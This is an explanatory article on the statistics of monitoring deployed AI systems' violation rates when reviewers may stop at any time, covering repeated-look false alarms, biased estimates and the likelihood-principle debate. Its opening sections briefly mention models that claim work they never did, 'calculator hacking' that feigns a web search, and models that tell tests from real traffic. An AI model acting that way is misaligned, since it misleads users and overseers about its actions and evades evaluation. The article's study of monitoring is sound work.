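# Monitoring the safety metrics of deployed AI systems when reviewers may stop at any time

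## Running safety metrics, and who may stop watching them

Safety monitoring of a deployed AI system measures how often the system's outputs break a stated standard. For example, a chat assistant should not help with violence, and a coding agent should not claim to have finished work it never did. An output that a grader judges to break the standard is a *violation*, and the *violation rate* is the probability that an output drawn from the system's traffic is a violation. A monitoring team cannot observe that rate directly, so it estimates the rate from a count of violations that grows by the day. People look at the count along the way, and at any point one of them may decide to stop counting or to take the system offline. The count at that moment is harder to interpret than it seems, because its earlier ups and downs influenced the timing of the decision. Medical researchers met the same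 difficulty decades ago in clinical trials, where they inspect results while patients are still enrolling.

Developers also test their models before release, but those tests have limits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication based on three workshops and 87 papers, reports that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models can tell a test from ordinary traffic. Many tests also consist of deliberately hard prompts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warned that scores on one such set for its voice model GPT-Live do not indicate safety across all production traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study,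 examined how well hard prompts predict live behaviour. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the hard prompts gave the right direction of change 54% of the time, little better than chance.

### From traffic to a rate

A running metric is calculated from a sample of traffic. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, enterprise customers, other firms' use of the models through the API, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. They acknowledge that the resulting rates best represent this filtered slice. If violations are more common among the excluded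 customers, a larger sample of the same slice will not reveal it.

Someone or something then has to grade the outputs. Human graders are slow and expensive at this scale, and Rao and colleagues report that true labels for live traffic often come late or never. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, is much cheaper, but developers usually tune classifiers for blocking rather than counting. In its notice *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. A count of those triggers would overstate the violations, and it would also omit any harmful exchange the classifier missed.

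The remaining option is a *judge model*, an AI model that grades the monitored system's outputs. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5 Thinking did this for 20 categories of misbehaviour. It labelled only the assistant's final reply in each conversation, so earlier violations were not counted. The researchers describe their rates as the outputs of fixed measurement procedures that "may be imperfect". Every violation rate is a rate of outputs graded as violations, so a biased grader shifts it however many conversations the team collects.

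The last ingredient is the denominator, the number of outputs graded. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, or about 0.035%. Measuring rates this low requires large samples. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that one event in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.001%, but that the true rate must be roughly 0.003% for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one event. Finding no events in 100,000 conversations is therefore compatible with a true rate of one or two in 100,000.

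Some published safety scores resemble running metrics but are not. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a grading model check outputs against its policies on a fixed set of conversations that resemble production data. This produces a score for a model on that set rather than a count that accumulates while people watch.

### Who may stop, and what

A *reviewer* here is anyone who sees the running results and can stop either the monitoring or the deployment. If a reviewer withdraws the system, its traffic ends, so no further live data can show that the withdrawal was a mistake. Stopping only the monitoring leaves the system answering users without anyone tracking its safety metrics.

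The developer can do both. It runs the system and holds the logs, and Sheahan and Carroll note that outside evaluators generally cannot see real users' conversations. Authority may be divided inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) also stated that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, but that is different from a power to withdraw a model already in use. This division of authority may have changed since then. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

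Outside evaluators have less power. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on November 16, 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four evaluators receive access to some internal resources, which can include model checkpoints and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An evaluator can end its own work and publish a bad result, but somebody else must act on the finding to take a model offline. Before the agreements, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

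A government can sometimes halt a deployment from outside. On June 12, 2026, the United States applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards; no violation rate had crossed a limit. A single finding can therefore halt a deployment, and any count in progress, on a date that nobody had planned for.

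It is unsettled who should hold which of these powers. Rao and colleagues record workshop participants asking "If anything is found, who can act on it?" They also list how often to monitor and when to stop re-evaluating a model among the open questions.

### Two claims, and who gains from an early stop

A running count of violations can support the claim that the violation rate is too high or that it is acceptably low, but failing to establish one does not establish the other. For example, a team that has graded forty conversations and found no violations has no grounds for an alarm, but it also has little evidence that the rate is acceptably low.

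The developer usually gains by stopping early with a verdict of "acceptably low", because grading costs money and a favourable result helps it keep the product on sale or offer it more widely. It is therefore tempted to stop when the count looks good, and to call the data preliminary and carry on when the count looks bad. Participants in the NIST workshops said that some parties have incentives to withhold information that is useful to society but unfavourable to themselves. An outside evaluator may lean the same way if it hopes for another contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that a California legislator, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, is concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an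 open letter with more than 100 signatories, would forbid any payment that depends on the findings. This would remove the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but perhaps not the hope of another contract.

Stopping early with a verdict of "too high" benefits anyone who wants the system withdrawn or fears blame for leaving it running. A regulator may expect more criticism for missing a harm than for ordering a suspension that proved needless. An evaluator may get more attention for raising an alarm than for reporting that the rate is acceptable. Users also benefit if the rate really is too high, because each further day of monitoring exposes them to more violations.

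Stopping early is often the right thing to do, and monitoring that forbade it would be hard to defend. But a conscientious reviewer who stops at an alarming count distorts the statistics exactly as much as a hostile one who follows the same rule.

### The running example and its vocabulary

The example used throughout is a monitoring team that draws 100 conversations at random from an assistant's traffic each day and grades them. Each conversation counts as one output, which either is a violation or is not. The reviewers have agreed in advance on a *tolerated rate* of 1%, the highest violation rate they will accept, and a *rate of concern* of 2%, which they want to be able to detect. Both figures are far above the rate of calculator hacking and were chosen because they are easy to follow. Unless stated otherwise, the grades are correct, the conversations are independent of one another and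 the true rate stays constant. Real traffic fits these assumptions less well. Williams and colleagues found that rates often moved more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions complicate that comparison.

A *hypothesis* is a statement about the unknown rate that the data might contradict. To support the claim that the rate is too high, the team tests the hypothesis that it is at most 1%, and raises an alarm if the data contradict this strongly enough. To support the claim that the rate is acceptably low, the team needs data that strongly contradict the hypothesis that it is above 1%. That takes a lot of data when the true rate is only just under 1%, so a team may settle for ruling out rates of 2% or more. This result is weaker, and the team should report only that the rate is below 2%.

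The *false alarm rate*, which statisticians call the type I error rate, is the probability of ever raising an alarm when the system meets the standard. *Power* is the probability of raising an alarm when the system's true rate is too high, and it depends on how far that rate exceeds the standard. The team in the example would want high power at a true rate of 2%. A true rate of 1.2% also breaks the standard, but the same test will probably miss it. For a given number of conversations, requiring stronger evidence before an alarm lowers both the false alarm rate and the power. The way to improve one without worsening the other is to grade more conversations.

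A *p-value* is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of data at least as unfavourable to it as the data observed. For the hypothesis "at most 1%", the team computes the p-value at exactly 1%, the rate within that range that makes a high count most likely. A small p-value means that so many violations would be surprising from a system that meets the standard. It is not the probability that the system meets the standard, though even people who use p-values professionally often misread it that way. A team that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at or below 5% has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, provided it computes the p-value only once, at a sample size fixed beforehand.

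A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the rate, computed from the sample. The "95%" in a 95% interval means that if the same study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

A *look* is an inspection of the results so far, after which someone could decide to stop. The *stopping rule* is whatever determines when monitoring ends. "Grade for thirty days" is a stopping rule, and so is an unspoken habit of continuing until the chart looks reassuring. If the decision to stop depends on the results so far, the practice is called *optional stopping*. Repeated looks with a chance to stop at each raise the false alarm rate above its nominal value and, for the same reason, make confidence intervals miss the true value more often than their stated level implies.

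To see why, imagine a thousand teams that monitor identical assistants, each with its own random sample of conversations. Each team grades the same number of conversations, fixed in advance, and then computes a single 95% interval. About 50 of the intervals will miss the true rate. If the teams had fixed a larger number, about 50 would still have missed, but not entirely the same 50, because some teams with a bad early run would have recovered and others would have drifted into error. Far more than 50 teams therefore hold a wrong interval at some point. When the sample size is fixed, only the teams that are wrong at that size report an error, but a team that is free to stop may report at any point when it is wrong.

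Some stopping rules make teams stop exactly when their interval excludes the true rate. For example, if the true rate equals the tolerated rate, and every team stops and publishes as soon as its interval lies wholly above the tolerated rate, then every interval published this way excludes the true rate, even though each team calculated its interval correctly.

An ordinary confidence interval keeps its usual coverage when monitoring ends for reasons unrelated to the results. Apollo's team, for example, is to work inside OpenAI for four months. A monitoring contract with a fixed term like that would meet this condition if it ran to its scheduled end whatever the count was. The usual coverage is no longer guaranteed if somebody could have shortened or extended the contract because of the count.

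## What repeated looks do to false alarms and to estimates

Repeated looks raise the false alarm rate and bias the violation rate that a team reports when it stops. Even when the alarm is correct, the reported rate can be twice the true rate.

### How false alarms accumulate

The statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect on false claims in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969). They considered researchers who test a true hypothesis at the 5% level, collect more data, test everything again at 5%, and claim a discovery as soon as one p-value falls below 5%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the results for equally spaced tests of a difference between two treatments:

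| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives matching values and cites the 1969 paper for them. The current guideline for reporting clinical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, puts the rate for five interim analyses at about 19%. This appears to be an error, since 19% is the value for ten analyses.

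The ninth of ten equally spaced looks uses 90% of the data used at the tenth, so the two tests usually agree. Because of this overlap, ten looks raise fewer false alarms than ten independent tests at the 5% level, which would have a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The rate depends on how much the data grow between looks as well as on the number of looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, illustrates this with a simulation of a school experiment in which the treatment has no effect. Testing after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000, produced a false positive in 37.6% of 20,000 runs. That agrees with the table's value for 100 looks, but the rate would have been different if the looks had been scheduled differently.

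Clinical researchers were slow to act on these results. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, the early papers were highly mathematical, and McPherson's two-page article of 1974 was probably the first to offer one simple table. Pocock surveyed a random sample of cancer trials registered between 1972 and mid-1975. Of the 40 investigators who replied, 33 had analysed results while the trial was running, most often every four or six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

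Pocock's table is for a two-sided test, which reacts to differences in either direction, and for measurements that follow a bell curve. The monitoring team in the running example tests only for too many violations, and its counts are small whole numbers. Its false alarm rate is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose that the true rate is 1% and that the team raises an alarm on any day when the p-value for the whole count is at or below 5%:

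| Day | Conversations so far | Violations needed for an alarm | Chance of that many on this day | Chance of an alarm by this day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 6 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 300 | 7 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 400 | 9 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 500 | 10 | 3.1% | 6.4% |

The chance of a false alarm at any single look is below 5% because no threshold number of violations gives exactly 5%. On the first day, the probability of three or more violations is 7.9% and that of four or more is 1.8%, so the team has to wait for four before raising an alarm. The false alarm rate therefore starts well below 5%, but daily looks use up that margin by the fourth day. By the fifth day the rate is 6.4%, about double the 3.1% for a team that looks only on that day.

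### Why endless looking always ends in a false alarm

A team that has long avoided a false alarm can still raise one, which may make the last row of Pocock's table less surprising. As data accumulate, the observed rate settles towards the true one, but the test also becomes more sensitive. The test measures how far the observed rate is from the hypothesis in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A two-sided 5% test rejects the hypothesis when the deviation exceeds 1.96 standard errors, whatever the sample size.

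According to the law of the iterated logarithm, if the hypothesis is true and the n observations are independent, that standardised deviation keeps returning, with probability 1, to values arbitrarily close to √(2 ln ln n). This quantity grows extremely slowly, from about 1.97 at a thousand observations to 2.29 at a million and 2.58 at a trillion, but it has no upper limit. The deviation must therefore eventually exceed 1.96 or any other fixed threshold, and a stricter threshold only delays the false alarm. The theorem describes the long run and does not predict the deviation at any particular sample size.

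If a team looks at its data after 100 conversations, then after 10,000, then after a million, each look uses a hundred times as much data as the one before. The earlier conversations make up only 1% of the data at each new look, so the new result barely depends on the previous one. Each look therefore adds a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and a team that keeps looking this way is almost certain to get one eventually.

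The medical literature sometimes gives weaker support for this point. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* cites a simulation for the claim that the p-value must eventually fall below 5%. A simulation has to stop at some point, so it can only suggest this result, which the theorem proves.

No team looks forever, and the false alarm rate grows slowly enough that even 1,000 looks give 53% rather than nearly 100%. But a deployed assistant may produce traffic for years, whereas a clinical trial eventually runs out of patients. Waiting until the sample seems large enough doesn't help much either. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments comparing two versions of a website, examined a rule of this kind. The experimenter rejects the hypothesis only if the p-value is below 5% and a standard sample-size calculator, given the effect observed so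 far, requires fewer observations than the experiment already has. With 10,000 observations, the false positive rate under this rule was still more than twice the nominal rate. Because the calculator uses the observed effect, a chance deviation large enough to look significant also reduces the calculated sample size.

### Measurements on AI systems

Several recent studies measured the inflation in settings closer to AI monitoring. In the closest of these, *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied how to detect that a judge model has changed its grading. His method for telling a changed judge from a changed system has the judge repeatedly score items from a fixed set with human labels. Li applied what he calls the industry default, a z-test on a rolling window of recent scores. The test measures a deviation in standard errors, and he repeated it at the 5% level whenever a new score arrived. Although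 nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of 60 simulated streams built from ratings of assistant answers and in 67% of 60 streams built from ratings of summaries.

These rates are higher than Pocock's table would suggest for the roughly 240 scores in each stream, probably in part because of the rolling window. A test that discards old scores is soon using an entirely new sample, which gives it another nearly independent chance of error, whereas the result of a test on all the data so far changes slowly.

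Li's results also show that such an alarm is weak evidence of a change. When he changed the judge partway through the stream of assistant answers, the z-test raised an alarm in all 60 streams, in 16 of them before the change and in 44 after it. But it also raised an alarm in three quarters of the streams without a change, so an alarm increases the odds of a change by only a third.

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a larger simulation, based on poker matches between AI agents. The researchers shifted the results of 71,439 hands so that the average gain was zero, then drew 5,000 hands for each of 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries. They checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the thirtieth onwards and stopped at the first interval that excluded zero. This procedure falsely indicated an effect in 1,227 entries, or 61%. Half of these false alarms came by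 hand 59, so about 31% of all entries had produced one within the first 30 looks. A short monitoring period is therefore no safeguard if the looks begin early. Repeated looks may not explain all of the 61%, though, because poker winnings vary so widely that an ordinary interval from thirty hands can be unreliable even at a single look.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) separated the errors caused by repeated looks from those caused by comparing many models. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 test items and calculated a range of possible ranks for each model, with a target error rate of 5% for all six ranges together. When they calculated the ranges once, at a point chosen beforehand, at least one range was wrong in 3.3% or 3.6% of runs, depending on the statistical test. When they looked 200 times, these figures rose to 30% and 51%. Both procedures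 corrected for comparing many pairs of models, but that correction does not protect against repeated looks.

In the same study, the inflation was smaller when the models were not exactly tied. When neighbouring models differed in accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, 200 looks produced errors in 4.6% and 11.7% of runs. A false alarm about a violation rate is also most likely when the true rate equals the tolerated rate. If the assistant in the running example had a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of four or more violations on the first day would be 0.2% instead of 1.8%. The published inflation figures are therefore close to worst cases, but a monitoring team cannot count on doing better because it does not know the true rate.

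*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring, five times per setting, with five common detectors that compared each day's batch of data with a fixed reference. The most dramatic result concerns the Population Stability Index, which compares two histograms and raises an alarm above a conventional threshold of 0.2. With no real change in the data, it raised an alarm on all 30 days at a batch size of 50, on 29 days at 100, on about 12 at 150 and on fewer than two at 200. These false alarms have little to do with repeated looks. The threshold stays the same however small the batch is, and in a small batch chance alone makes the histograms differ, so the detector would give false alarms even if the team looked only once.

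The results with fewer alarms are more relevant to repeated looks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, averaged 0.4 alarm days per month at a batch size of 50. The spread of the results implies one alarm in each of two simulated months and none in the other three. The test raised a false alarm on only about 1% of days, yet two of the five months contained one. Five months are too few for a precise estimate, but the figure is plausible because a 1% risk on each of thirty independent days gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The detailed counts are identical with and without a stricter threshold corrected for the number of tests, although Singh writes that this correction greatly reduced false alarms.

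Repeated looks also raise the error rate of confidence bounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated data with a true average of 0.6 and calculated a lower bound that should exceed the true average 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they checked it once at a fixed sample size. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

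### The rate reported at the stop

A small example shows the bias in the reported rate. Suppose that 10% of a system's outputs are violations and that two teams each grade at most two outputs. One team stops as soon as it finds a violation, and the other stops as soon as it finds a clean output. Each reports the fraction of its graded outputs that were violations.

| Stopping rule | Outputs graded | Probability | Reported rate |
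|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after a violation | violation | 10% | 100% |
| | clean, violation | 9% | 50% |
| | clean, clean | 81% | 0% |
| Stop after a clean output | clean | 90% | 0% |
| | violation, clean | 9% | 50% |
| | violation, violation | 1% | 100% |

The average rate reported under the first rule is 0.10 × 100% + 0.09 × 50% + 0.81 × 0%, or 14.5%. Under the second rule it is 0.90 × 0% + 0.09 × 50% + 0.01 × 100%, or 5.5%. Both teams graded correctly and reported everything they saw. The averages differ because the first team stops early only when the first output is bad, which leaves no second output to lower the rate, while the second team stops early only when the first output is good.

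Pooled across runs, the outputs show no such bias. In a thousand runs under the first rule, about 100 stop after one output and 900 continue to a second, for a total of 1,900 outputs. There are 100 violations among the first outputs and 90 among the second, and 190 out of 1,900 is 10%. A thousand runs under the second rule cover 1,100 outputs with 110 violations, which is also 10%.

This is an instance of *Wald's identity*, a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. If each output has the same probability of being a violation, the expected number of violations equals that probability times the expected number of outputs graded. This holds for any stopping rule that uses only past results, as long as the expected number of outputs graded is finite. It holds because the team decides whether to grade each output before seeing it, and the next output has a 10% chance of being a violation whatever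 came earlier.

The average of the reported rates goes wrong because it gives every run the same weight. A run that stopped after a single violation counts as much as a run twice as long. Pooling the violations and dividing by the pooled outputs weights each run by its length. The size of the bias follows from the identity. If N is the number of outputs graded in a run and R is the reported rate, then N × R is the number of violations, and

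average of R − true rate = −Cov(N, R) / average of N.

Here Cov(N, R) is the covariance, which is negative when short runs tend to give high rates and positive when they tend to give low ones. Under the first rule, the covariance is −0.0855 and the average length is 1.9 outputs, which gives a bias of +4.5 percentage points. The bias will be small if most runs are about the same length.

In the running example, if the true rate is again 1% and the team stops at its first alarm or, if there is none, after day 5, about 5.3% of runs stop before day 5. The estimated rate in those runs averages 3.2%, more than three times the true rate. It averages 0.96% in the remaining runs and 1.07% over all runs. The overall bias is therefore slight, but anyone who hears only about the runs that stopped early gets a figure that is far too high.

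The exaggeration also affects correct alarms. If the true rate is 2%, the system breaks the standard, and the team has a 14% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. But a first-day alarm requires at least four violations in 100 conversations, so the reported rate will be 4% or more. The reviewers would be right to act, but their estimate would be at least double the true rate. That error could matter if they must choose between a patch and a withdrawal, or if someone later compares the figure with the rate of a repaired model.

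Stopping early when the results favour the developer biases the estimate downward instead. If the true violation rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that the first 100 conversations contain no violations. A developer who publishes at that point reports 0%. An ordinary confidence interval for zero violations in 100 conversations would extend to about 3%, so a reader who saw it could tell that the true rate might be well above zero.

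### Clinical trials that stopped early

In real trials, estimates can move a lot between looks. Pocock followed a trial comparing two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. At five successive looks, the share of patients whose tumours shrank was 24, 13, 2, 17 and 18 percentage points higher with the second combination. The reported advantage could therefore have been large or almost zero, depending on whether researchers stopped at the first look or the third. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives this early instability as one reason why a p-value below 5% is not enough to justify ending a trial.

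*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that researchers had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that had not stopped early, to look for this bias. The relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others. If the completed trials of a drug found that it cut the risk by 20%, a typical stopped trial would have reported a cut of about 43%.

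Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to this gap, which makes sense because a rule can hold the false alarm rate at 5% and still stop the trial when the estimate happens to be high. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. For a monitoring team, the events are violations, and at 100 conversations a day with a 1% violation rate, it would take 500 days to collect 500 of them.

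Critics of the comparison object that the completed trials are a selected group too. Trials with lucky early results drop out of that group, so the remaining trials tend to understate the effect. In the two-item example, under the rule that stops after a violation, the runs that stopped early have a pooled rate of 100%, and the runs that continued have 90 violations in 1,800 outputs, or 5%. The true rate is 10%, so treating the completed runs as the truth overstates the error in the stopped ones, and excluding the stopped runs gives half the true rate. An average over all trials, weighted by size, can be nearly unbiased.

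The objection is sound, but it helps only a reader who has all the trials. Someone who reads a report about one withdrawn system has a single result, and probably heard of it because monitoring ended in an alarm. The unremarkable runs that would balance it may never be published, or may not exist, since a developer usually deploys a given model only once. For that reader, the relevant figure in the running example is 3.2%, not 1.07%. Statisticians can correct an estimate for the way a study stopped only if they know the stopping rule.

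### When looking does no harm

Inspecting the count every hour does no harm if the count cannot influence when monitoring ends, which results people report, or how the system runs. This condition can be hard to ensure. Pocock warned that investigators who repeatedly see interim results may behave differently for the rest of the trial, so he recommended some secrecy. Similarly, engineers who see a violation count climb may adjust a filter, which would change the rate during the measurement.

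Some looks that lead to a stop don't raise the false alarm rate but still cause other errors. Suppose a team plans a single test for "too high" on day 30 but lets the developer end monitoring earlier, without any verdict, if the count is low. The false alarm rate cannot rise above 5%, because an early stop only removes opportunities for an alarm. However, the team will miss some systems whose rate is too high, and by Wald's identity the rates it reports will be too low on average. If the developer then presents the early stop as evidence that the rate is acceptably low, that claim is subject to the full error inflation from repeated looks.

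The harm from repeated looks also depends on what a reader wants to learn from the numbers. All the error rates above describe how often a procedure goes wrong over many repetitions. Many Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and update it with data, think the stopping rule should not affect what a given set of data means.

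## Whether the stopping rule changes the evidence

The standard example in this dispute, from Lindley and Phillips's *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (1976), is a coin that has landed heads 9 times and tails 3 times. An experimenter suspects that the coin favours heads and tests the hypothesis that it is fair. If the plan was to toss 12 times, the p-value is the probability of 9 or more heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, which is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. If the plan was to toss until the third tail, the p-value is the probability of 9 or more heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails, which has probability 67/2,048, or 3.3%. At the 5% level, the same tosses are therefore significant under the second plan but not the first, whereas a Bayesian analysis gives one answer for both, as the textbook chapter *The likelihood principle*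 points out.

The same ambiguity can arise in monitoring. A report of ten violations in 1,000 conversations could come from a team that planned to grade 1,000 conversations or from one that planned to stop at the tenth violation.

### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

The *likelihood* of a possible rate is the probability of the observed data if that rate were the true one. Call the coin's probability of heads θ. If 12 tosses are planned, 9 heads and 3 tails can occur in 220 orders, so the likelihood is 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³. If tossing instead ends at the third tail, the last toss must be a tail, which leaves 55 orders and a likelihood of 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³. The first likelihood is four times the second at every value of θ. According to the *likelihood principle*, two results whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor carry the same evidence about the unknown rate, provided the statistical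 model is correct.

If the decision to stop depends only on results already seen, the stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not contain θ. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must therefore treat the stopping rule as irrelevant to the evidence about θ.

Bayesian analysis satisfies the principle automatically. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents beliefs about the rate before the data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives the *posterior*, which represents the updated beliefs. The rescaling removes any constant factor. Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation", a passage that Rouder (2014) quotes in *Optional stopping*.

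Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it errs over many repetitions, accept the algebra but reject the likelihood principle. A p-value depends on results that could have occurred but did not, and the stopping rule determines which results could have occurred. Berger, Wolpert and colleagues, in *The Likelihood Principle* (1988), thought it very strange that a frequentist could not analyse data without knowing the stopping rule. Some Bayesians add that the rule is only an intention in the experimenter's head. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who quotes these arguments in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), replies that although the experimenter chooses the rule, its effect on the error rate is a fact about the experiment. Her reply seems right for monitoring, where even an unspoken stopping rule raises the false alarm rate.

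In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published a famous proof of the likelihood principle from two weaker principles that many frequentists accept. Mayo (2013) disputes the proof and notes that Birnbaum himself came to reject the likelihood principle.

Some statisticians hold positions in between. George Barnard argued in the 1940s that the stopping rule was irrelevant, but he later limited this to choices among fully specified hypotheses. He thought the rule did matter when an investigator asks only whether the data fit a single hypothesis, with no alternative in mind. On his view, a team could ignore the rule when comparing a 1% violation rate with a 2% rate, but not when asking only whether the count is consistent with 1%. Gelman (2014), a Bayesian, writes that the stopping rule enters an analysis through inference and through checks of the model. In a comment on Mayo's post, he adds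 that stopping based on the data affects how robust the conclusions are to wrong assumptions. For example, if violations come in clusters, a team that stops during a cluster and treats its conversations as independent will be too confident that the rate is high.

### Armitage's objection

Peter Armitage made the best-known objection at a 1959 meeting, published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962). He agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but considered this a flaw. He argued that if an experimenter deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, a reader who does not know this will be misled. He also asked whether an experimenter could keep sampling until the true value lay far out in the tail of the posterior.

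Savage answered that this was impossible, and gave an example. An urn holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. An experimenter wants to convince others that it is mostly red, and draws balls, replacing each, until the data are at least ten times as probable if the urn is mostly red as if it is mostly black. Each red ball multiplies that ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the probability of ever reaching that lead is 1/27.

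But the answer is less reassuring when the unknown quantity can take any value. Savage considered an experimenter who samples until the odds that a quantity is positive rather than negative have risen tenfold. If the quantity is negative, the experimenter's chance of success, averaged over the prior, is at most one tenth. Savage acknowledged, however, that a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed if the true value is only slightly negative. He did not find this objectionable, because a person with a broad prior was confident from the start that the value was not close to zero.

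Armitage's worry is fully justified for one common choice of prior. If measurements follow a bell curve and the prior treats all values alike, a 95% Bayesian interval has the same endpoints as a 95% confidence interval. An experimenter who samples until the interval excludes zero will therefore eventually succeed, even if the true value is zero. Berger and Wolpert, as quoted by Mayo, concede this but maintain that the reader is misled only from a frequentist viewpoint. Someone who holds this prior gives zero probability to the true value being exactly zero, which is the case in which the error is certain.

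David Cox objected to priors that do set aside some probability for exactly zero. They usually spread the rest so widely that values close to zero get very little, and he argued that this partly prejudges the question.

In the running example, suppose the assistant's true violation rate is exactly 1%, and the team's prior is a smooth curve over all rates. If the team grades without limit, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 1% will eventually pass 95%, by the law of the iterated logarithm. It will very probably also pass 95% if the true rate is slightly below 1%. The false alarm rate averaged over the prior can still be low. If one acceptable assistant in fifty has a rate this close to the limit, and all of them trigger an alarm, they add only two percentage points to that average.

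### What Bayesian calibration promises

A Bayesian analysis is *calibrated* if, for example, the hypotheses to which it gives odds of 9 to 1 are true nine times out of ten. Rouder tested this with simulated experiments in which the true effect was either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. He stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Stopping this way changed how often each value of the odds occurred, but the odds still matched the actual proportions. They also matched when he stopped at the first p-value below 5%, a rule that raised the false positive rate of the ordinary test to 11.5%.

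Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) proved in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* that this holds for any stopping rule that uses only past and present data. The proof uses the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If the experimenter stops with a Bayes factor of 9, the sequence of results up to that point is nine times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The stopping rule depends only on the sequence, so the same sequence makes the experimenter stop whichever hypothesis is true. If the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, nine out of ten such sequences come from the first.

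Their simulation shows how this fits with the frequentist results. They ran 100,000 experiments, half of them with no effect, and declared an effect when the Bayes factor exceeded 9. With a single test after 100 observations, they declared an effect in 1.8% of the experiments that had none. When they tested continuously and could stop early, this rose to 6.0%. But 9% of the effects they declared were false, which is below the 10% implied by odds of 9 to 1. The average experiment needed about 55 observations.

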